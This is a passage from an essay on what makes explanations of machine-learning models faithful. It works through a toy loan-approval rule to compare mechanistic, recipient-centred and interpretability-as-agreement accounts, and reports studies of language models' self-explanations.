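The pair program passes every test against the algorithm "look for a complete pair", because it has a variable for each of the algorithm's values. The either-or program has no variable for "A and B", so only some combination of its four checks could represent it.

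| Profile | "A and B" | "A or C" | "A or D" | "B or C" | "B or D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | false | false | false | false | false |
| C and D only | false | true | true | true | true |
| all four | true | true | true | true | true |

Two interventions rule this out. In both, the researcher starts with the empty profile and replaces the value of "A and B" with its value from another profile. In the first, the other profile has all four factors, so "A and B" is true and the algorithm gives a denial. The either-or program denies only if all four checks are true, and they are all false for the empty profile, so the researcher has to replace all four to match the algorithm. In the second, the other profile has only C and D, so "A and B" is false and the algorithm still approves. But all four checks are true for this profile too, so replacing them makes the program deny.

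All seven denied profiles produce the same four values on the four checks, so by this stage the program has lost the information about which pair was complete. Under either program, {A, B} is a sufficient reason (as defined in the previous section) for denying an applicant with all four factors. But "The program found high debt together with a short credit history" faithfully describes only the pair program.

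Scores between 0 and 100 per cent need careful interpretation. Suppose a researcher aligns "A and B" with all four checks of the either-or program anyway and tries all 256 combinations of base and source profile. The program agrees with the algorithm on 184 of them, or 72 per cent. It would also agree on 184 if the researcher pasted nothing in, so the score is little evidence for the alignment.

### Approximate agreement

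Sun and Toneva's definition of a faithful interpretation allows some error. Given a circuit *K* and a task, which is a set of inputs, an algorithm *A* is an η-faithful interpretation of *K* if *A* abstracts *K* and their outputs differ by at most η on every input in the task.

For example, suppose a network that has learned the loan rule scores denied profiles between 0.96 and 1 and approved profiles between 0 and 0.03. The rule outputs 1 for denial and 0 for approval, so the error is at most 0.04. If the rule also abstracts the network's circuit, it is a 0.04-faithful interpretation.

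The number η bounds only the output error. The requirement that *A* abstracts *K* constrains the causal structure, and Sun and Toneva split it into two conditions. Someone who sees the circuit's values must be able to infer all the algorithm's values from them, and intervening before translating must give the same result as translating before intervening. The either-or form of the rule has an output error of zero for the pair program, but it isn't an interpretation of that program. "A or C" is false for an applicant with no factors and true for an applicant with only A, while the pair program's two intermediate values are false for both, so no one could infer "A or C" from them.

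How much structure this involves depends on the algorithm's level of detail. An algorithm that goes straight from the profile to the decision, with no intermediate values, is a perfectly faithful interpretation of both loan programs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat the fidelity of LIME, the surrogate method from the previous section, as approximate abstraction by an algorithm with only an input and an output. At the other extreme, every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself. Neither kind of interpretation helps much in understanding how the model works, so a claim of η-faithfulness has to specify the algorithm's variables as well as a value for η.

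In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalises to new data has internal structure that already explains its behaviour. They call the ideal account of this structure the ur-explanation. They define an explanation *E* as explanatorily faithful to a model over a distribution of data to the extent that, at each layer *i*, the activations *s*ᵢ given by *E* closely match the model's activations *x*ᵢ. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs.

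In one way this is stricter than causal abstraction, which lets whole layers go without a counterpart in the algorithm. In another way it is weaker, because it compares values on ordinary inputs and doesn't mention interventions. The causal requirement appears in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability, which sets four conditions on an explanation:

- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself.
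- It is ontic, so it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it traces the steps that lead to the output.
- It is falsifiable, so an experiment could show it to be wrong.

The explanation "The program looks for a complete pair" satisfies all four conditions for the pair program. It is equally falsifiable as an explanation of the either-or program, and the interventions above show that it is false there. The Shapley values from the previous section, which give each factor a score of 1/4, fail the causal-mechanistic condition because they don't describe any steps.

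Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics, in which case its ur-explanation might not be very interesting. They also say that the whole enterprise depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. The phrase "closely match" also leaves a gap in the definition. An algorithm's values are things like true and false, while a network's activations are lists of numbers, so comparing them requires a translation. The mechanistic view is most vulnerable in the choice of that translation.

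### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then some φ matches almost any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. By this standard, a network that solves a task would be a faithful implementation of every algorithm that solves it. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including repeated ones, and has five assumptions:

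- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own and still leave one unused in every layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

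Most of these assumptions are mild for large networks. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training if rounding is ignored. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

The either-or program violates the second assumption, since its four checks are the same for all seven denied profiles. That is why it could fail the test so clearly. A small addition removes this protection. Suppose the program also stores a copy of the applicant's four factors and has one spare bit, normally 0, and that neither affects its decision. To force "A and B" to a value it already has, a researcher does nothing. To force it to the opposite value, the researcher does the following:

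1. Read the applicant's factors from the stored copy.
2. Work out what the pair program would decide for this applicant with the new value of "A and B".
3. Set all four checks to true if the answer is "deny" and to false if it is "approve".
4. Set the spare bit to 1.

This procedure is reversible because the stored copy determines what the checks were before. An invertible alignment map can therefore carry it out, and the program now agrees with the pair algorithm on all 256 interchange interventions for "A and B". But the program still computes its decisions exactly as before and never looks for a complete pair, which the alignment map does in step 2. The proof of the theorem also relies on a layer that identifies the input, activations that produce any desired output, and a spare neuron.

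The theorem proves only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one could be found by training neural networks as maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to". The algorithm records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned and outputs the other name. The researchers tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The maps achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

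The experiments have limits, though. On the task with two pairs, an algorithm that begins by copying the first input stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were not powerful enough. A map trained on sentences with one set of names also had low accuracy on sentences with other names. But the maps in their main experiments worked on unseen test data, so simple memorisation can't explain all of the results.

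### What could justify a restriction

The natural reply is to restrict the alignment maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard already define when a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of admissible translations. Sun and Toneva prove that some restriction is necessary. Without one, any two circuits can be translated into each other if they have the same outputs and each has at least one variable that doesn't affect those outputs. The mechanistic view would then be equivalent to the behavioural one, because comparing mechanisms would amount to comparing outputs.

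Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. One argument for this is that later parts of a network can easily use information available in linear form. Another is that researchers have found linear representations of variables in language models for tasks such as arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, some small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences stored each symbol's position in the size of its activation vector, which no linear map can separate out.

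It isn't clear what counts as a linear representation. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which Sutter and colleagues cite as evidence of non-linear representation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the same research as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension. The evidence for linear representations is also weaker than it looks, because researchers who search only with linear maps will find only linear representations.

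Sutter and colleagues do report a result in favour of linear maps. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement at the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. They say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Even the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that the map itself had learned part of the task.

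Another possible criterion, generalisation, would rule out the map that failed on new names, but not the map for the loan program with a stored copy. The loan program's map is correct for every combination of profiles, so it has no unseen cases to fail on. A penalty for complexity would count against that map because it contains the pair program's rule. But it is hard to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled the same question for probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Running the same kind of map on an untrained network is still a useful check. If it scores just as well there, its score on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network learned.

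A restriction could also come from a theory of representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss three criteria for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. The stored copy in the loan program carries information about A and B, but the program doesn't use the copy to decide, so it fails the second criterion, which seems right. The criteria are harder to apply to a trained network, where the states may be visible only after a translation. Researchers would have to decide which translations to allow before asking what the system uses.

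The most promising justification may be the original reason for wanting a mechanistic explanation, which was to predict what happens on new inputs and after modifications. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that generalisation and prediction are the most fruitful way to approach these questions. On this basis, an alignment should predict the effects of changes that people might make to the model, including changes that weren't used to find the alignment. The pair algorithm predicts that deleting the check "A and B" would leave four denied profiles. The either-or program with a stored copy has no such check, and deleting any of its four checks gives eight denied profiles, so the alignment doesn't predict the effect of a deletion despite its perfect score on 256 interventions. But which changes matter depends on what people intend to do with the model, so a restriction justified in this way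 would make faithfulness depend on their purposes as well as on the network.

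## Explanation as a change in what the recipient believes

On the recipient-centred view, an explanation succeeds if the person who receives it ends up with more accurate beliefs about the model.

People ask for explanations because they lack information. A true statement that the recipient already knew scores zero under a definition that measures the change in the recipient's beliefs, but it can still score well under one that only compares the statement with the model.

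The behavioural view also assumes a recipient, although it rarely describes one. The infidelity measure, for example, assumes a reader who adds up the scores of the removed features. Yang and colleagues argue that every explanation method has an explicit or implicit model of the learner, and that researchers should make it explicit so that they can test it. The same issue arose in the mechanistic view, where the choice of alignment map seemed to depend on what people intend to do with the model.

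### What the recipient already knows

The philosopher Gärdenfors (1980) proposed that a fact needs explanation when it is surprising, meaning that someone would have given it a low probability before learning it. An explanation is information that would have made the fact less surprising. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, adapt one of his examples. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers that she has just been in Rome. This is a good explanation if Bob can infer that it was sunny there, but a poor one if he knows that it rained all week.

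In the loan example, a bank employee who knows the rule but hasn't seen the applicant's file expects a denial with probability 7/16 if all 16 profiles are equally likely. Learning that the applicant has high debt raises this to 5/8, and also learning about the short credit history raises it to 1. Gärdenfors measures explanatory power by this raised probability. The 5/8 equals the sufficiency of "A is present" in the behavioural measures, but here the probabilities are the employee's beliefs, not frequencies among applicants.

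Making a fact less surprising is not enough to explain it, though. Harding and colleagues repeat a standard counterexample, in which a man takes birth control pills. Learning this might make someone who knew little about biology less surprised that he doesn't become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't.

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore require a cause. They start from the set *K* of situations that the recipient considers possible. A statement explains a fact relative to *K* if it meets four conditions:

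- The fact holds in every situation in *K*, so the recipient already accepts it.
- In every situation in *K* where the statement is true, it is a sufficient cause of the fact.
- No smaller part of the statement meets the condition about causes.
- The statement is true in some situations in *K* and false in others, so the recipient doesn't already know it.

Once the employee hears about the denial, *K* contains the seven denied profiles. "The applicant has high debt and a short credit history" meets all four conditions. "The applicant has high debt" fails the condition about causes, since the other pair causes the denial for an applicant with A, C and D. Halpern and Pearl call such a statement a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. High debt contributes to the denial in four of the five denied profiles that contain it, so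 the statement's goodness is 4/5.

The applicant, by contrast, knows the file but not the rule. Halpern and Pearl cover this case by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. Their example is a man with lung cancer who worked in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows about his job needs to be told how asbestos causes cancer, but if they know that already, the explanation should tell them about his job.

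Halpern and Pearl's basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. "High debt and a short credit history" would count as an explanation for the employee even if the applicant had only missed payments and many recent applications. They point out that a truth requirement is easy to add, and anyone using their definition to judge faithfulness would need it.

### Choosing what to tell a learner

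The recipient from the first section knows that the applicant has all four factors and gives each of the three possible pairings a probability of one third. Suppose the bank can send one of three messages, all of them true:

- **Sufficiency message:** high debt and a short credit history are enough for a denial (A and B suffice).
- **Reversal message:** removing the high debt and the missed payments would reverse the denial (removing A and C reverses it).
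- **Shapley message:** each factor has a Shapley value of 1/4.

A message provides log₂(1/*q*) bits of information, where *q* is the total probability the recipient had given to the pairings that fit it. The sufficiency message fits only the true pairing, since an applicant with just A and B would be approved under the other two, so it provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The reversal message rules out only the pairing of A with C and B with D, under which an applicant left with B and D would still be denied, so it provides log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. The Shapley values would be 1/4 under any of the pairings, so they provide 0 bits.

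Bayesian Teaching, the framework of Yang and colleagues, turns this kind of calculation into a rule for choosing explanations:

*P*_T(*e* | Θ) = *P*_L(Θ | *e*) *P*(*e*) / [ sum over all available explanations *e′* of *P*_L(Θ | *e′*) *P*(*e′*) ]

The target Θ is whatever the teacher wants the learner to conclude about the model. *P*_L(Θ | *e*) is the probability the learner assigns to Θ after receiving *e*. *P*(*e*) is the teacher's initial preference among explanations, which can favour simple ones. *P*_T(*e* | Θ) is the probability that the teacher chooses *e* when the target is Θ. The more likely an explanation is to lead the learner to the target, the more often the teacher chooses it.

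If the target is the true pairing, the learner gives it a probability of 1 after the sufficiency message, 1/2 after the reversal message and 1/3 after the Shapley message. A teacher with no initial preference then chooses these messages with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. But if the target is the belief that clearing A and C would secure the loan, the learner gives it probabilities of 1, 1 and 2/3, so the teacher has no reason to prefer the sufficiency message to the reversal message. The best explanation therefore depends on the target as well as on the learner.

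A message can be an example instead of a statement. Showing the recipient a denied applicant who has only A and B has the same effect as the sufficiency message, and showing an approved applicant who has only B and D has the same effect as the reversal message. Bayesian Teaching often uses such examples, selected from the model's training data. Yang and colleagues also describe LIME and SHAP in these terms. For LIME, the target is the model's decision boundary near the input, the explanation is a set of weights, and the assumed learner turns the weights into a straight boundary.

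Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested the approach on people. Participants looked at a picture and predicted which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an image classifier would give it. Seventy-six participants received no explanation. Another 66 saw four example pictures that had led a simulated learner to the classifier's answer, and maps of the pixels that mattered most. The first group predicted 49.8 per cent of the classifier's answers correctly, and the second 55.0 per cent.

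Without explanations, people tended to assume that the classifier would agree with them. They correctly predicted 85 per cent of its right answers but only 33 per cent of its mistakes. With explanations, these figures were 79 and 44 per cent. The overall gain depends on the experiment having included twice as many mistakes as right answers. If the same rates applied to a classifier that was right 90 per cent of the time, explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from about 80 to 75 per cent.

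### Predicting the model's other decisions

The prediction test is simpler to run because it doesn't require a model of the learner. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does with related inputs, a property researchers call simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the observer predicts the output for the explained input, from counterfactual simulation, where the observer sees the original input, output and explanation and predicts the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation that only reveals the original output doesn't help the observer predict the new one.

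Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The loan recipient predicts 14 of the 16 profiles correctly without an explanation. The sufficiency message raises this to 16, a normalised gain of 1. After the reversal message, the recipient knows that the model approves applicants with only A and C or only B and D, but assigns a probability of 1/2 to denial for the other four profiles with two factors. The model denies two of these and approves two. A recipient who makes the same guess for all four gets two right, so the total stays at 14 and the gain is 0. The Shapley message also leaves the total at 14.

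The test's result also depends on which related inputs it uses. If it used only profiles with one factor removed, which the recipient already predicts correctly, no explanation could improve on the baseline.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes/no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained their answers. For most datasets, the related question used another real record that differed in at most two features, which avoided the odd combinations a random edit might produce. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, then predicted the answer to the related question with and without the explanation, for 1,000 pairs of questions per dataset.

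| Model that explains itself | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Explanations that misled all five predictors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

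Across all 18 models, accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain was between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. The gain varied widely between tasks and was, for example, 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes but 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations by Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4 per cent. In the income prediction task, explanations were more likely to mislead all five predictors when the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect, which counts against the idea that the models were mainly hiding social bias.

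A model that sometimes answers at random cannot be predicted perfectly, however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues measured this randomness in two models by asking each the same questions repeatedly. A predictor who always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 per cent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

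It is harder to show that the explanations reveal anything about the model that wrote them. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the original gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

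Some of it also came from correcting the predictors. Without explanations, they wrongly expected the answer to change in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where it stayed the same, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. The stronger predictors made fewer of these mistakes and gained less, about 5 percentage points compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Even after normalisation, the gains are roughly 23 per cent for the stronger predictors and 33 to 36 per cent for the weaker ones, so the same explanations score as more faithful when the predictor is weaker.

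*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a later paper, applied a similar test to different tasks and found no benefit. Two Qwen models wrote the explanations, and the five predictors ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After the Qwen models were trained further, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations made specific, confident claims about what would change the answer, and these claims were often wrong. The paper suggests that its result may differ from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. If so, their positive result holds for short records with a fixed list of features but may not extend to open-ended use.

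An explanation can be well written and still fail the prediction test. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted how another model would answer changed questions about a text. The most useful form of attribution was showing the predicting model the most influential sentence. Rewriting the top-scoring evidence as fluent prose produced only very small gains. This counts in favour of the prediction test, since fluency could easily make an explanation more plausible.

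*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raises a different concern, that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanations and answer from their own knowledge of the subject. Subtracting the baseline removes the credit for answers the predictor would have got right anyway. But a good explanation may still produce no gain if the predictor doesn't use it, so a gain of zero doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is poor.

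### What an explanation is worth for a decision

An applicant who wants a loan may not care about predicting decisions for other people. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. They describe a decision problem by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the payoff for each action in each state, and the probabilities that connect the states with the information the decision-maker sees. The value of a piece of information *V* is

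value(*V*) = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅)

Here *R*(*V*) is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees *V* and then chooses the best action, and *R*(∅) is the expected payoff of the best action chosen without seeing *V*.

Suppose the applicant can fix two of the four factors, and that getting the loan has a payoff of 1. To break up both pairs, the applicant must fix one factor from each. Before any message, every choice of two factors works under two of the three pairings, so the chance of success is 2/3. The sufficiency message reveals the pairs, so the applicant can then succeed for certain. An applicant who receives the reversal message can also succeed for certain, by fixing A and C. The Shapley message leaves the chance at 2/3.

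| Message | Information (bits) | Profiles predicted correctly | Chance of success with two fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 of 16 | 2/3 |
| A and B suffice | 1.58 | 16 of 16 | 1 |
| Removing A and C reverses the denial | 0.58 | 14 of 16 | 1 |
| Shapley values of 1/4 each | 0 | 14 of 16 | 2/3 |

The three measures therefore give different results for the reversal message. It has a little over a third of the information of the sufficiency message and doesn't improve the prediction score, but it is worth as much to this applicant as the sufficiency message. The recipient still doesn't know whether A belongs with B or with D, but that doesn't affect the plan to fix A and C.

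Part of the disagreement comes from counting only right and wrong guesses. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, recommends proper scoring rules, under which people get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Squared error is one such rule. Before any message, the recipient's squared errors over the 16 profiles add up to 4/3. They fall to 1 after the reversal message and to 0 after the sufficiency message. Every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule, so researchers can ask people for their beliefs and their actions in the same study. This helps show whether people learned nothing from an explanation or learned something but failed to use it.

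Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from an input's features and the model's prediction adds nothing to the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Their main example is a doctor deciding on a biopsy, where the unknown state is whether the patient has the disease. An ideal doctor would already have extracted everything relevant from the X-ray, so explanations can help only because real doctors fall short of this ideal.

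The result doesn't apply to the loan applicant, because the unknown state in that case is the rule itself. The ideal decision-maker in the proof knows the true probabilities that link the signals to the state, but the applicant can't deduce that link from a file and a denial. An explanation therefore gives the applicant new information.

The result suggests first checking whether a decision like the doctor's leaves room for improvement. Guo and colleagues estimated that using the patient's data perfectly would raise the doctor's expected payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the best fixed policy achieves. Explanations without the patient's data were worth much less, although example patients were worth more than LIME or SHAP scores. They measure the actual benefit separately, as the causal effect of giving an explanation to human decision-makers. The evidence for such a benefit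 is weak so far. In a meta-analysis they cite, adding explanations to AI advice didn't significantly improve people's decisions.

### Explanations as part of a conversation

Harding and colleagues add a speaker, who chooses what to say with the listener's decision in mind. Their model has four steps:

1. A listener who takes messages literally discards every situation in which the message is false. A message of the form "because X" is false unless X is an actual cause.
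2. The listener tends to choose the action with the highest expected payoff.
3. The speaker anticipates this and chooses a message that leads to a good payoff in the actual situation, after subtracting the cost of producing and processing the message.
4. A more sophisticated listener also considers why the speaker chose that message over the alternatives.

The goodness of an explanation is the listener's expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it, both calculated for the actual situation.

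In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob also has a thatched roof and wonders whether to replace it. He considers it equally likely that such fires result from thatch, from drought, from either one, or only from both together. The last is correct. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" each rule out one of his four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But his decision depends on whether thatch is a cause, so the explanation about the roof is more useful to him.

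The message about the drought can even do harm. Replacing the roof has a payoff of 0, while keeping it has a payoff of −1 if thatch causes fires and 1 if it doesn't. If Bob is only moderately consistent in choosing the better option (a rationality parameter of 1 in the model), the probability that he replaces the roof is 62 per cent before any explanation, 73 per cent after the message about the roof and 58 per cent after the message about the drought. A perfectly rational Bob would replace it in every case.

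True messages can harm perfectly rational recipients too. Suppose another applicant with all four factors can fix only A and D, and that this would cost 0.6 when the loan is worth 1. Before the reversal message, the chance of success appears to be 2/3, so the applicant pays, gets the loan and ends up with 0.4. After the message, the chance appears to be only 1/2, so the applicant doesn't pay and ends up with nothing, even though fixing A and D would have worked. Guo and colleagues' measure would still give a positive value to finding out whether removing A and C reverses the denial, because it averages over both possible answers. Under Harding and colleagues' measure, the answer the applicant actually received has a goodness of −0.4.

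The speaker often doesn't know what decision the listener faces. For such cases, Harding and colleagues suggest assuming by default that the listener is trying to pick the variable most likely to change the outcome in a randomly chosen situation. This assumption would miss the value of the loan messages. If all profiles are equally likely, changing any one factor changes the decision with probability 3/8, whichever pairing is true, so none of the three messages would help the listener choose.

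A listener can also learn from what the speaker leaves out. In another example from Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. When Alice says "because you were late", Bob can infer that Charlie isn't cross about the birthday, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. Halpern and Pearl's definition rules out this explanation because Bob already knew that he was late. Harding and colleagues' account explains why it is useful, although such inferences are reliable only if the listener's assumptions about the speaker are correct.

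### False explanations and different starting points

One objection to defining faithfulness by an explanation's effect on beliefs is that false explanations can improve predictions. Suppose someone believes that the bank denies everyone with high debt and approves everyone else, which gives the right decision for 11 of the 16 profiles. If the bank then falsely tells this person that it denies anyone with three or more factors, the number of correct predictions rises to 14.

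A defender could reply that the person still has false beliefs about two profiles, and that a true explanation would have raised the score to 16. This reply works only when the false statement is about decisions, because a sufficiently thorough test will find the errors. A false statement about the computation can still lead to a perfect score. If the bank uses the either-or program, a person who is told "the program looks for a complete pair" predicts all 16 decisions correctly, even though the statement is false.

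Bayesian Teaching could count this as a failure if its target were the program's steps instead of its decisions. But choosing the target then means choosing between the behavioural and mechanistic views, and the recipient-centred view offers no independent way to choose. Someone who wants to know how to get a loan has a good reason to choose the decisions, while someone who plans to modify the program has a good reason to choose the computation.

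Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, try to measure understanding more broadly. They define an explanation's effectiveness as the recipient's understanding afterwards minus their understanding beforehand, so effectiveness can be negative. Understanding is a product of several quantities, including how much information the recipient has about the subject, how concisely they store it, how well it connects with their other knowledge and how well they can use it. Another factor is 1 if the recipient claims to understand and 0 if they don't. A person who predicted all 16 loan decisions but felt too unsure about the rule to claim to understand it would therefore have an understanding of zero. Cope and McBurney acknowledge that parts of the measure cannot be computed and need replacing.

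The dependence on prior beliefs makes explanation methods hard to compare, because a mediocre explanation can look impressive when its audience is badly misinformed. "The model denies anyone with three or more factors" adds three correct predictions for the person who believed in the debt rule, but none for the original recipient, who was already guessing that.

Different prior beliefs can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a recipient assigns probability 1/2 to the true rule and 1/2 to "deny anyone with a short credit history". High debt and a short credit history are enough for a denial under both rules, so the sufficiency message provides 0 bits. The reversal message provides 1 bit, because an applicant who fixed only A and C would still have a short credit history and be denied under the simpler rule. The Shapley message also provides 1 bit, because the simpler rule would give B a value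 of 1 and the other factors 0. The sufficiency message, which was the most informative for the original recipient, is the least informative for this one.

Supporters of the view can accept this for a single applicant, because different people need to hear different things, but an auditor comparing two banks needs a standard audience. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five predictors partly for this reason. The predictors largely agreed on how to rank the 18 models (0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but all five were language models, which may share expectations that a loan applicant doesn't have.

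## Interpretability as agreement between the model's inference and the user's

Some people can predict a model's decisions without any explanation, because their own reasoning gives the same answers. A definition of interpretability can therefore leave out explanations and compare the model directly with its user. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a definition, and *Foundations of Interpretable Models* refined it later that year. Both papers call the property inference equivariance.

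The original example is Donald Duck, who has lost the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display that shows numbers from 0 to 10. At position 6 the display shows 1 and he sweats. At position 4 it shows 2 and he is comfortable. He translates "position 4" as "medium heat" and "2" as "comfortable", without knowing what the display measures. He can then predict his comfort from the wheel position either by reading the display and translating it, or by translating the position and reasoning from what he knows about heat. If both methods always give the same answer, the thermostat is interpretable to him.

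In general, a model *m* is interpretable to a user with inference *h*, through a translation τ, if

τ( *m*(*x*) ) = *h*( τ(*x*) ) for every input *x*

The left side of the equation is the model's decision, translated by τ into the user's terms. The right side is the decision the user works out after τ translates the input. The equation resembles the one for causal abstraction, but with a person in place of the algorithm and no interventions. The translation only has to work in one direction, so Donald doesn't need to turn "comfortable" back into a wheel position.

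For the loan rule, the result depends on both the user and the translation.

| What the user believes | Translation | Profiles on which user and model agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more factors lead to a denial | literal | 14 of 16 |
| The pairs are AC and BD | literal | 12 of 16 |
| The pairs are AC and BD | swaps "short history" and "missed payments" | 16 of 16 |
| The pairs are AB and CD | literal | 16 of 16 |

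A model is therefore interpretable only relative to a particular user. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* also treats interpretability as a spectrum, so a model is partly interpretable if its inference and the user's agree on only some inputs. The paper gives no formula for the degree of interpretability, and a simple count of the inputs on which they agree would depend on which inputs were chosen, just as a surrogate's fidelity does.

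A surrogate adds a second comparison, because the surrogate has to agree with the model and the user has to agree with the surrogate. The user who expects denial at three or more factors agrees perfectly with a surrogate that follows the same rule, but is wrong about the model on two profiles.

Checking the equation input by input quickly becomes impossible because a model with *n* yes/no features has 2ⁿ possible inputs. Agreement on a sample does not guarantee agreement on the rest. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, there are about 10³⁰ inputs, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* overstates this number of inputs as greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰.

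### Fewer things to check

The proposed remedy is to describe inputs by a small set of concepts *C* instead of all their features *X*. The concepts must keep the information that matters for the decision *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Once the user knows the concepts *C*, the other features must also add no information about *Y*, so *I*(*Y*; *Xⱼ* | *C*) = 0 for every feature *Xⱼ* outside *C*. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* calls a decision conditionally interpretable if it meets this condition, and uses the term "lossless latent space" for a space of concepts that keeps this information in fewer dimensions.

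The two yes/no concepts "A and B" and "C and D" are enough for the loan rule. If all profiles are equally likely, the four factors carry 4 bits of information and the two concepts carry 1.62 bits, including all of the 0.99 bits needed to determine the decision. The user has four cases to check instead of 16, and one of them, "neither pair is complete", covers nine profiles.

Barbiero and colleagues also point out that people can keep only about seven variables in mind at a time. They imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works each day, and a light that shows which one. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes a similar design for models, in which each input determines which parameters the model uses from a fixed memory. Such a model at a bank might apply one short rule from a rulebook to each applicant. A user could check every rule, but would still have to predict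 which one the model will apply.

### Keeping the meaning of terms

The swapped translation in the table shows why agreement on decisions is not enough. The user believes that high debt goes with missed payments. The translation swaps the labels "missed payments" and "short history", so it describes an applicant with A and B as having A and C, and the user correctly predicts a denial. The two errors cancel out on all 16 profiles.

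They stop cancelling out when the user acts without the translation. Suppose this user has all four factors, can fix two, and chooses the high debt and the short history. The user believes this breaks up both pairs, but missed payments and many recent applications remain, so the model still denies the loan.

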